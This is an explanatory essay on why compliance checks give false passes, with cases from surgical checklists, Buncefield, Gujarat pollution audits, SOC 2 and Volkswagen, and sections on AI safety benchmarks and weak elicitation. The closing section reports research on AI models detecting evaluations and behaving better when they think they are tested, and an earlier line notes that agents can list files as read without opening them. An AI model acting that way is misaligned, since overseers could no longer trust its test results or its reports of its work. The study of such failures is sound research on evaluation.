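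Many experts blamed the way hospitals had used the checklist. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial that Leape wrote to accompany the study. Leape argued that "gaming is universal" and that if a hospital requires a checklist, whoever is responsible for the paperwork will make sure every box is ticked. Leape thought the checklist had probably failed because it "was not actually used".

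Letters followed in June under the title *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Robblee, Weiser and colleagues, 2014). The correspondents included Haynes and the surgeon Atul Gawande, both from the WHO pilot, and Urbach, Govindarajan and Baxter replied in the same issue. Gawande also detailed his objections in *When checklists work and when they don't*, a guest post on a health policy blog. He had helped develop the checklist, so he had a stake in the answer, but his objections are specific enough to examine one by one.

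Gawande's first objection is that the study was too small to detect the change it measured. About a fifth of the operations were eye surgery, which almost never kills anyone. Urbach and colleagues answer that more than 200,000 operations were plenty to reproduce the large effects in earlier studies. Both are right, because Gawande has a smaller effect in mind. The statistical uncertainty runs from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, which rules out a fall close to the pilot's near-halving but allows for a smaller benefit that would still matter. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in the 106,370 operations in the second window.

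Gawande also thinks the study measured results too early. When US veterans' hospitals introduced the checklist with a day of team training, deaths took three months to start falling and then kept falling for a year. But Urbach and colleagues tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results.

A later study of children's surgery, *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario* (O’Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford, 2016), allowed more time. It compared a full year before public reporting with a full year after it, at 116 hospitals. The complication rate was 4.08 per cent before and 4.12 per cent after, with reported use of the checklist again above 98 per cent. This weakens the argument about timing, but only for complications in fairly low-risk patients. Only one patient died in nearly 29,000 operations, so the study couldn't have found a fall in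 deaths. O'Leary and colleagues also suggest that the checklist may have little left to prevent where serious harm is already rare (a ceiling effect).

The remaining explanation is that the checklist never saved as many lives as the pilot suggested. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) complain in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* that few of their critics considered this. Many items, such as marking the surgical site, were already routine in North American hospitals, and the claimed benefit was larger than the combined effect of the individual steps.

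They also warn about studies that compare operations with complete and incomplete checklists. Teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die, so patients with complete checklists will do better even if the checklist has no effect. Any compliance record can mislead in the same way, because a complete file may indicate an easy case in which people had time to fill in the form.

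The argument continued in 2019 in a *BMJ* debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* Haynes and Gawande pointed to Scotland, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39 per cent during a carefully supported safety programme that included the checklist. They also cited South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22 per cent at hospitals that completed a similar programme. Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick replied that there was no effect on deaths across South Carolina as a whole, and that hospitals that finish a demanding programme probably differ from the others in many ways. They still want hospitals to use the checklist, because it improves teamwork.

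Ontario's teams seem very likely to have used the checklist less than they reported, given what observers have found almost everywhere else. Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence may explain their result, but that doesn't show how many lives full use would have saved. Hospitals would have reported 98 per cent compliance whether teams used the checklist faithfully and it didn't help, or nurses ticked the boxes while the teams skipped the steps. Gawande compares this to running a drug trial without knowing whether the patients took the drug. The unreliable record hid poor practice from the ministry and left the province unable to learn whether its policy worked.

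### Signs that a check did not take place

Readers of a compliance record can rarely watch the work, but they can look for traces of the conditions that produced Toronto's ticks.

The most telling sign that a record is unreliable is an entry made before the event it describes. A debrief box ticked before the first cut can't be a report of the debrief. To spot this, a reader needs the time of each entry and a separate source for the time of the event, such as the anaesthetic log. Completed forms often leave out both. The Copenhagen record did not show when each item took place, so the researchers had to rely on video. With the infusion pump, the hospital could get the time of each tick from the company's software. If draining the battery takes six hours and the tester ticked "low-battery alarm tested" ten minutes after switching the pump on, nobody had finished that test. Entries made long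 after the event are also suspect, but less so, because many people do the work first and write it up at the end of a shift.

It also helps to ask for a blank copy of the form and find out what happens when someone answers "no". A form can make that answer unusable, for example by requiring a written explanation, alerting a manager or preventing the file from being closed. One test is to ask how many "no" answers the organisation recorded last year. If there were none across thousands of checks, a "yes" may only mean that somebody needed to close the file.

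Uniform answers are a weaker sign, because some checks do happen nearly every time, as the North American time-outs did. They matter when the record varies less than the work would. In 31 of the 45 Copenhagen operations, nurses ticked most of the sign-in list, and all 31 records had ticks for the same 12 of its 15 items. Video showed that no operation in the study completed more than 60 per cent of the sign-in items. The best place to look is the step that people have most reason to skip. Observers have seldom seen as many sign-outs as time-outs, so a hospital that reports equal numbers is making an unusual claim.

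Too few failures can be a warning as well. Even safe pumps fail the strong dose test 2 per cent of the time. If failures are independent, 200 honest tests would all pass less than 2 per cent of the time. When a company's records show 200 tests and no failures, the testers may have skipped some of the tests or someone may have left the failures out.

Finally, the person who signed may not have been able to see the check. In Toronto, the nurse who corrected a blank box might have started work after the step was over. Comparing signatures with the staff rota would reveal some of these cases. A signer who was present may still be unreliable. Turley and Brindle (2026) point out in *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the Belgian study, that the person who reports compliance usually belongs to the team and may be under pressure to report good results.

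The head of quality who signed the pump checklist may not have seen any of the twenty tests. They may still have signed honestly, but their signature adds little to what the testers wrote unless they asked to see the raw results. The same problem arises with software that reports on its own work, since an AI agent can list a file as read without having opened it. In each case, the reader should ask what the signer saw and whether they could have signed without seeing anything.

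## Finding out whether the check could have caught a fault

Even if the raw results satisfy the hospital that a tester really ran the infusion pump's dose test, the test may have had little chance of catching a wrong dose. It may have checked the wrong thing, such as whether the company has a dose-testing procedure. It may have covered too few cases. Or it may have covered the right cases without comparing the pump's doses with the correct ones. It matters which of these happened, because repeating the test won't help if it checks the wrong thing.

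### Checks that look at the wrong thing

Early on 11 December 2005, more than 250,000 litres of petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people and starting a fire that lasted five days. The tank had two protections against overfilling. The gauge that showed the fuel level in the control room and triggered alarms had stuck, and the independent switch that should have closed the valves when the fuel rose too high also failed.

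The switch was tested periodically, and the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), a report by the British regulators of major accident hazards, explains how it could still be useless after a test. The switch had a small lever that had to stay horizontal in normal use. To test the switch, a technician raised the lever, which set off the alarm circuit just as rising fuel would. The technician then had to return the lever to the horizontal and padlock it there, because the switch was disabled if the lever dropped any lower. The firm that installed the switch seems to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and did not fit one.

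A technician could therefore run the test properly, hear the alarm, truthfully record a pass and leave the tank unprotected. The test showed that the alarm circuit worked with the lever up, but the depot's safety depended on the lever's position afterwards. This also breaks link 6, because testing could change the system that had just passed.

Independent auditors had examined the depot's management systems too. The COMAH Competent Authority concluded that auditing and monitoring had "focused on whether a system was in place", without testing its quality or checking whether staff used it and whether it worked. Some of the paperwork was itself poor, and the written procedures for filling tanks gave little detail. But the regulators thought the explosion might well not have happened if the depot had followed its own safety manual. The manual required a list of safety-critical parts, for example,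 but the depot's list was inaccurate. The depot's electronic defect log did not show that the gauge had stuck 14 times in the three months or so before the explosion. An auditor who checked only whether the list and the log existed could have found nothing wrong with either.

The auditors did notice some important things. In 2004 they advised that the people overseeing contractors should be as competent as the risk of the work required, but the depot seems to have done little about it.

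In *The process safety audit*, Allford compares Buncefield with BP's US refineries, which the Baker inquiry examined after the Texas City explosion. At the refineries, too, auditors had mainly checked that the legally required systems were in place. Allford says companies are more inclined to check that they do what they say they do than that they do what they should. In a survey Allford reports, all the large multinational companies inspected plant or observed work during their audits, and all but one interviewed staff, so auditors staying in the office with the paperwork doesn't fully explain the problem.

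Investigators of accidents other than these two disasters have made similar complaints. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, searched 44 major accident reports for statements about what an audit could have achieved but did not, and found nine kinds of failure. Some audits misjudged how serious a threat was, or did too little about a known problem that was getting worse. Others caused confusion about their purpose, neglected the critical hazards, or concentrated on paperwork at the expense of operations. Some were "failing silently", meaning the auditors missed a threat while praising the site's performance.

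The study can't show how often audits fail, because it includes only places that had a major accident, and the investigators knew the outcome when they wrote. But silent failure is especially misleading to anyone reading the record, because the audit's praise makes a dangerous site look better than one that nobody has audited.

The remedy is to examine the protection as it will be when people rely on it. At Buncefield, that meant going to the tank after a test and looking at the lever. For the pump's low-battery alarm, it means letting the battery run down with the pump set up as it would be on a ward.

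### Checks that look at too little

A test of the right thing can still miss a rare fault. Suppose the pump company runs 1,000 dose calculations and every one is correct. If the true failure rate were 0.3 per cent, the chance of a clean run would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5 per cent, and a higher failure rate would make it even less likely. Statisticians therefore say, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

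*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the general formula for n trials without a failure:

upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − (1 − confidence)^(1/n)

After n trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is close to 3 ÷ n, unless n is very small. Getting the bound below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials with no failures.

If hospitals used the software ten million times a day, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 30,000 wrong doses a day. The trials can't show where the real number lies between zero and that. To bring the bound down to one wrong dose a day, the company would need about 30 million clean trials. A confidence level of 95 per cent doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 0.3 per cent, because that chance also depends on how likely the pump was to be safe before the test.

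The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose that 2 per cent of real doses are for infants, that the program gets all of them wrong, and that all 1,000 trials used adult weights. The record would show no failures, but the true failure rate would be 2 per cent, nearly seven times the supposed upper bound. Or suppose the tester drew ten cases at random from real use and ran each a hundred times. If the program always gives the same answer to the same input, those 1,000 runs count as only ten trials, and the bound is 26 per cent.

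Many test records contain failures that engineers have since repaired. For these records, the useful figure is the chance that the next use will bring a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. A classic estimate, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 500 trials turned up 12 faults, all of different kinds, the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind is about 12 in 500, or 2.4 per cent. If the 12 faults were of two kinds, with six of each, the estimate is zero, and the testers have probably found most of what they were likely to find. A summary that reads "12 faults found, 12 fixed" would fit both cases.

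*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. The usual guarantees assume that the number of trials is fixed in advance, but developers tend to keep checking the results and stop when the results look good. The paper's upper bound remains valid whenever the developer stops. The paper also adapts the bound to test tasks that differ from real use in a known way. This adaptation would help the pump company if it knew it had tested too few infant doses, but not if it had never thought of infants.

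### Checks that run everything and notice little

Software companies often report code coverage, which is the share of a program that their tests run. Statement coverage counts the program's instructions, and branch coverage counts the alternative paths at each decision, such as "if the patient weighs less than 10 kilograms". Coverage of 100 per cent means that the tests ran every instruction or path being counted, but they may not have checked the results. If a test runs the whole dose calculation but checks only that the program does not crash, the calculation is fully covered and the test will pass even when the dose is wrong.

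Mutation testing is a more direct way to find out whether tests can catch faults. A tool makes many copies of the program and plants one small fault in each, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". It then runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that make at least one test fail. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test could catch them. Researchers try to leave these out of the score.

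Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, describe a date-checking program that rejects a date in April if the day is less than 1 or more than 30. The planted fault changes "less than 1" to "1 or less", so the program wrongly rejects 1 April. Only a test of that date can reveal the fault. When they asked a language model to write tests, it often used day 0, which both versions reject, and valid days from the 2nd onwards, which both accept.

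For another program, the model's tests ran every line and branch but caught only 4 per cent of the planted faults. If real faults resembled the planted ones, those tests would have a false pass rate of 96 per cent. This is an extreme case. When Wang and colleagues told the model which faults its tests had missed, the tests then caught about 89 per cent of planted faults on average in each of two collections of programs.

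The best-known study of coverage, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014), built 31,000 sets of tests by picking at random from the existing tests of five large Java programs. Sets with higher coverage generally caught more planted faults, but largely because they contained more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate. Comparing only sets of the same size lowered the correlation from at least 0.80 to almost zero for one program, while for another it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage may be a sign of inadequate testing, but high coverage does not show that the tests are effective.

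AI models now write many tests, and *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeats the analysis for these tests. Eleven language models wrote more than 100,000 tests for 318 pieces of Java code with known, real bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, coverage was a good guide to which model's tests would catch the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 for branch coverage, but a poor guide to which of a single model's sets of tests were better. When the models worked from the code that still contained the bug, coverage correlated only weakly with catching bugs in every comparison.

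In one of their examples, a function that compares two pieces of text should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even if the program stores the two in different formats. The faulty version treats them as unequal. A model given this version treated the behaviour as correct and wrote a test that requires the answer "unequal". The test passes because of the bug and would fail if someone fixed the bug.

A company preparing a release is in the same position, because it doesn't know whether its code is correct. If it has an AI model write tests from the finished pump software, every line may run and every test may pass, but the tests may only confirm the software's current behavior, including any faults. Mutation testing doesn't solve this problem, because it starts with tests that pass on the existing program, and a test that exposes a bug fails on that program. The hospital should therefore ask where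 the tests' expected answers came from. Comparing the pump's doses with a pharmacist's table can catch a wrong formula that a comparison with the program's own earlier output would miss.

The hospital should also ask whether the tests covered unusual inputs. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 sets of tests written by four language models. The tests tried a missing value in 35 per cent of the cases where one was relevant, and a negative number in 24 per cent. For simple true-or-false inputs, the figure was above 93 per cent. The tests also rarely checked error-handling code. People who write tests have the same bias towards normal use, and overall coverage and mutation scores do not reveal it. On a ward, the neglected cases would include a nurse leaving the weight field empty.

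### How this applies to AI safety evaluations

Many safety evaluations of AI models use a benchmark, a standard set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. All three weaknesses can affect these evaluations.

A benchmark measures the wrong thing if its scores don't predict how the model behaves in use. Kaur compares benchmarks to substitute measures in drug trials, where lower blood pressure can stand in for fewer heart attacks only if it predicts fewer heart attacks in the patients who will take the drug. Likewise, a benchmark's prompts have to resemble what people will really ask, and good behaviour on them has to carry over to other prompts. Kaur cites research in which safe behaviour did not carry over between prompts that had the same meaning but a different structure. If a model has only learned to refuse one style of request, even ten times as many prompts in that style will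 not reveal the problem. Evidence that a benchmark is valid for one use may not hold for another, just as coverage predicted bug-finding when the models were given correct code but not when they were given faulty code.

Benchmarks also tend to be too small to detect rare harms. Kaur assessed eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Even if a model gave no harmful answers to 100,000 prompts, that would not double the odds that its rate of harm is 1 in 200,000 rather than 1 in 100,000.

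Weak elicitation, in which evaluators fail to draw out what a model can do, is like a test that runs faulty code without detecting the fault. An evaluator might ask for dangerous instructions once, in plain words, and record a refusal, while a determined user might try a hundred wordings, break the task into harmless-looking steps and give the model software tools. Kaur points out that a measured rate of harm depends not only on the model but also on how the evaluators prompted it, how they scored its answers and what kind of misuse they had in mind.

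Better elicitation can be worth far more than a longer list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled attempt to provoke harm would succeed with 90 per cent of high-risk models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If a single attempt of this kind fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to provide as much evidence that a model's rate of harm is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. By contrast, if a feeble attempt would succeed with 12 per cent of high-risk models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, its failure would raise the odds by only 2 per cent. An evaluation report could describe either attempt as "no harmful output found". (All of this assumes that the model does not recognise the test and behave differently.)

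Readers often can't tell how hard the evaluators tried. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 for no information on a topic to 2 for a full account. The average score was 0.35 for information on the evaluators' access to the model and their resources, such as time and computing power. Thirteen reports gave no information on this topic, and none gave a full account. The scores measure only disclosure, so some of the evaluations may have been excellent. Newer reports may also disclose more. But readers have little basis for estimating the false pass rate unless they know how many attempts the evaluators made, with what tools and with which safeguards switched on.

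### Whether a shallow check still rules out gross faults

One defense of shallow checks is that they at least catch the worst faults, and the arithmetic partly supports this. The table below shows how often a model would give no harmful answers on a 520-prompt benchmark, assuming the prompts are independent and resemble real use.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|
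| 1 in 100 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% |

If a reader considers models with a given rate of harm unsafe, the right-hand column shows the false pass rate. The same benchmark is an excellent check for a harm that occurs in 1 answer in 100 but nearly worthless for one that occurs in 1 in 100,000. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless and argues that developers should state which rates of harm a clean result can rule out. They can calculate these rates before running the test.

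But a check can catch even a gross fault only if it covers the conditions in which the fault appears. At Buncefield, the switch could not work at all, yet the periodic tests did not reveal it. The program that gets every infant's dose wrong would pass any number of tests at adult weights.

A pass can also lead people to relax other precautions. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the way the firms designed, installed and maintained the switch "gave a false sense of security". The depot relied more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, but the switch was often out of action.

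Even when a shallow check catches every gross fault, its value depends on how many unsafe systems have one. Suppose again that 70 of every 100 new pump models are safe, and that a shallow test passes all of them, catches every gross fault and misses every subtle one. If 25 of the 30 unsafe models have gross faults, a pass raises the hospital's confidence that a model is safe from 70 to 93 per cent. If only 5 do, it rises to 74 per cent. The second case is probably more typical of a final release check, because a pump's own engineers are likely to notice that it often gives the wrong dose long before anyone fills in the checklist.

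## Finding out whether the check was gamed

A check that was done and could have caught the fault may still give a false pass because somebody wanted a pass. Suppose the pump company pays an outside laboratory to run the dose test, and the laboratory knows it will lose the company's business if the pump fails the test. It then has a reason to report a pass whatever its instruments show. Or suppose the laboratory is honest, but the pump's software recognises the laboratory's usual sequence of flow rates and gives accurate doses only during that sequence.

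Both are gamed checks, but they need different remedies. Someone with no stake in the result who repeated the dose test would expose the laboratory but not the software, because the pump would pass again.

### When the plant pays its own auditor

The best measurements of what happens when a company pays its own auditor come from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that inspections were failing to control pollution, and ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

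The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. The board also punished polluters. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had its utilities disconnected at least once. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable.

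A plant could shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought in work. Dishonest auditors could also charge less than honest ones, because they settled the result with the plant in advance and didn't need to measure anything.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement. Their study covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system, which had four parts, and left the other 240 under the old one:

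- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.
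- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there did not expect this, and the results did not affect anyone's pay, so these readings show how auditors normally behaved. Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of the back-checks were within the legal limit. In the auditors' own reports, the share was 29 percentage points higher, so about 29 per cent of their readings falsely showed compliance.

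### What a pass was worth in Gujarat

The gap was widest for particulates, the fine dust and droplets in chimney smoke. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, while the back-checks found that 59 per cent did.

Out of every 100 plants, 41 complied, 59 did not, and the auditors passed 93. If all 41 compliant plants passed, so did 52 of the 59 violators, a false pass rate of 88 per cent. A pass should then raise a reader's confidence that a plant complied from 41 per cent to only 44 per cent (41 out of 93). If the auditors failed any compliant plants, they must have passed more violators to reach 93, and the figure would be below 44 per cent.

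For all pollutants together, the same calculation gives a false pass rate of 65 per cent, and a pass raises confidence from 56 to 66 per cent. Both calculations treat the back-check as the truth. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so two honest readings can differ, but that variation would make some of the auditors' readings too high and others too low. On average, their readings were clearly too low.

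A reported violation was probably much better evidence, because an auditor whom the plant had hired had little reason to invent one.

### What changed under the new system

Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and those firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't be explained only by the new system attracting more honest firms. The firms' behaviour depended heavily on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work.

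The plants also became cleaner, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the highest readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

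Yet the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution most, but many were still over the limit, so an official who tracked only the percentage of passes would have missed most of the improvement. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

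The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors get higher fees but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money without doing better work. If someone checks but plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still win business by being lenient. And an auditor assigned at random will still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy, because the pollution they reported under the new system jumped just as those payments began. But all the auditors in the new system moved to the new pay at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

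Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the effect could fade if back-checkers started colluding with auditors.

### Signs that the checker wanted a pass

Even without back-checks, a careful reader could have suspected that auditors in Gujarat were making up readings, because nearly three-quarters of the particulate readings under the old system fell in a narrow band just below the limit. An auditor who makes up a number tends to choose one that passes without looking too good.

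| Particulate readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | In the auditors' reports | In the back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks showed that the true readings did not bunch under the limit as the reported ones did. If the bunching had an honest cause, the true readings would have bunched too. For example, plants may spend only what it takes to get under the limit, or a regulator may have set the limit where most plants could just meet it. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors had no reason to hide a clean plant, so the most likely explanation is that many of them never took the reading and wrote down a safe number. That would mean many of these gamed checks were also unperformed checks. The new system reduced the bunching but did not end it.

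A reader can use this sign only if the record gives the measurements themselves, because a column of ticks would hide the pattern. Suppose the infusion pump must deliver within 5 per cent of the set dose, and the record lists 200 measured errors, 150 of them between 4 and 5 per cent. The company's engineers may have adjusted each pump until it was just good enough, or a tester may have invented the figures. If the hospital measured twenty pumps itself and found errors scattered from 0 to 9 per cent, it would know the figures were invented.

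Price is another clue, and a reader can often check it without access to the system. Plants under the old audit system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to carry out properly, and some people said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. When the usual price across a market is below the cost of the measurements, auditors are probably skipping many of them. A single cheap audit is weaker evidence, because the firm may be taking a loss to win a new customer.

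Counting the missing records is also useful. Roughly three plants in ten submitted no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found indications that, under the old system, these included especially dirty plants. A regulator that studied only the submitted reports would have seen a cleaner group of plants than the one it was responsible for.

### The allegations against Delve

Software companies also choose and pay the people who vouch for them. Their business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. A positive report is supposed to mean that the company has the right controls in place (Chio, 2026, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*). A hospital might ask the pump company for a SOC 2 report if the pump sends patients' data to the company's servers.

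McKenzie argues in *Delve into compliance theatre* that compliance regimes designed to spread from company to company have extended SOC 2 to many more firms, creating a market for cheap compliance. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that it says can get a company through the process in days rather than months.

The central allegation in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) is that the company Delve generated the auditors' tests and conclusions from its own template, and that outside audit firms then signed them without a genuine examination. DeepDelver is an anonymous writer whose employer was a Delve customer. These are one side's allegations, not the findings of a court or regulator.

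The evidence comes from a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally left open to the public, which linked to hundreds of customers' draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. The reports included 259 Type II reports, for which the auditor must test whether each control worked over a period of time. DeepDelver alleges that the tests and conclusions were identical in all 259. Each stated that one control could not be tested "because there no security incidents", with the same word missing. Some drafts also reportedly contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had supplied a description of its systems.

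The shared sentence is weaker evidence than the identical test results, because a firm that sells ready-made security policies will have many customers with the same policies, and an honest auditor could describe them in the same words. All 259 reports stated that the customer had made no significant changes to key staff during the period. If each customer had a 90 per cent chance of making no such changes, independently of the others, the chance that all 259 made none would be about 1 in 700 billion. At 99 per cent each, it would be about 7 per cent, but 99 per cent seems very high for young companies.

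Alternatively, the text may have been a placeholder. The leaked files were drafts, and auditors could have done their own tests and rewritten the results before signing. DeepDelver alleges that they did not. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would largely settle the matter. If the allegation is true, a customer with no security would have received the same conclusions as a careful one, and the report's likelihood ratio would be 1.

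Delve denies wrongdoing. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that the claims were false and that their audit reports were valid. The Tech (2026), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Delve's founders met, quotes Kaushik as blaming "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". Delve has also said that it does not issue compliance reports. The American Bazaar reports that the company describes itself as an automation platform that collects compliance information and gives auditors access to it. The start-up programme Y Combinator has since removed Delve, which a co-founder described as "parting ways", but a business partner's decision doesn't establish whether the allegations are true.

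Delve's pricing, as DeepDelver describes it, resembles what happened in Gujarat. Delve reportedly first quoted $15,000, then came down to $6,000 with a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test (an attempt by hired experts to break in) included. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, the experts would have earned at most $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the customer received only an automated scan.

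According to the same account, quite a few buyers who asked for the report never opened it and simply ticked a box of their own. Others asked for the penetration test results, and DeepDelver's employer had none to show. A request for one underlying document, picked by the buyer, takes a few minutes to make and is much harder to satisfy with a template.

### When the product recognises the test

In Gujarat, a plant could also have fooled an honest auditor. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters or turn down its boiler for the day and go back to normal afterwards. The auditor's report would be accurate for that day but wrong about the rest of the year.

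Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars to cheat the official American emissions test, which took place in a laboratory with the car on rollers following a fixed sequence of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

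The laboratory test measured the right gases accurately, but a car with the software would pass every time. Repeating the test would have added nothing, even at an independent laboratory, which would have got the same result as Volkswagen's own engineers.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by changing the conditions. They fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, depending on the car and the route.

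The third car, from another manufacturer, was mostly within the limit, which showed that a diesel could stay near it on the same sort of roads. This made the result much easier to interpret, because hills and traffic can make a car's emissions somewhat higher on the road than in the laboratory without any cheating.

Even then, the matter took more than a year to settle. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars, found emissions were still too high, and kept asking why. Volkswagen admitted the deception only after regulators made clear they would not approve its diesel models for the following year without an explanation.

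The equivalent of a road test for the infusion pump is to run it on a ward, at doses a pharmacist picks that morning, and compare its errors with those in the laboratory's record. The hospital doesn't need to know how the software might detect a test, as long as it changes enough conditions that the software probably won't detect this one.

### AI models that detect evaluations

Volkswagen engineers wrote the software that detected the test, but an AI model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Tests often contain clues, such as a made-up company, a puzzle in the format of a well-known benchmark, or an oddly convenient chance to misbehave. If training has rewarded good behaviour mostly in situations with such clues, a model may behave less well without them, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

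In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models can tell evaluations from real use. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92.

A developer might report that its new model takes fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the previous one, but shows more signs of knowing that it is being evaluated. These results alone don't show how much the model's behaviour has improved, because the drop may partly come from the model recognising the simulation and behaving better in it. Evaluators often look for evaluation awareness by reading a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". A model can detect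 a test without mentioning it, so a low count of such remarks is weak evidence that the model was unaware.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes the result. A model that recognises every test but behaves the same way everywhere is no less safe for it, like a driver who spots a speed camera when already under the limit.

Anthropic tried to find out in its 2025 system card for the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document describing the model's tests and their results. In about 13 per cent of transcripts from automated tests, the model wrote that it might be under test. Researchers then suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that seemed to represent the idea that a situation was fake. In some of these experiments the model misbehaved more often, which suggests that some of its good behaviour had depended on noticing the test. The method is imperfect, since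 interfering with a model's internal activity may change its behaviour for other reasons too. But like the road test, it changes what the system being tested can recognise and leaves the rest of the situation much the same.

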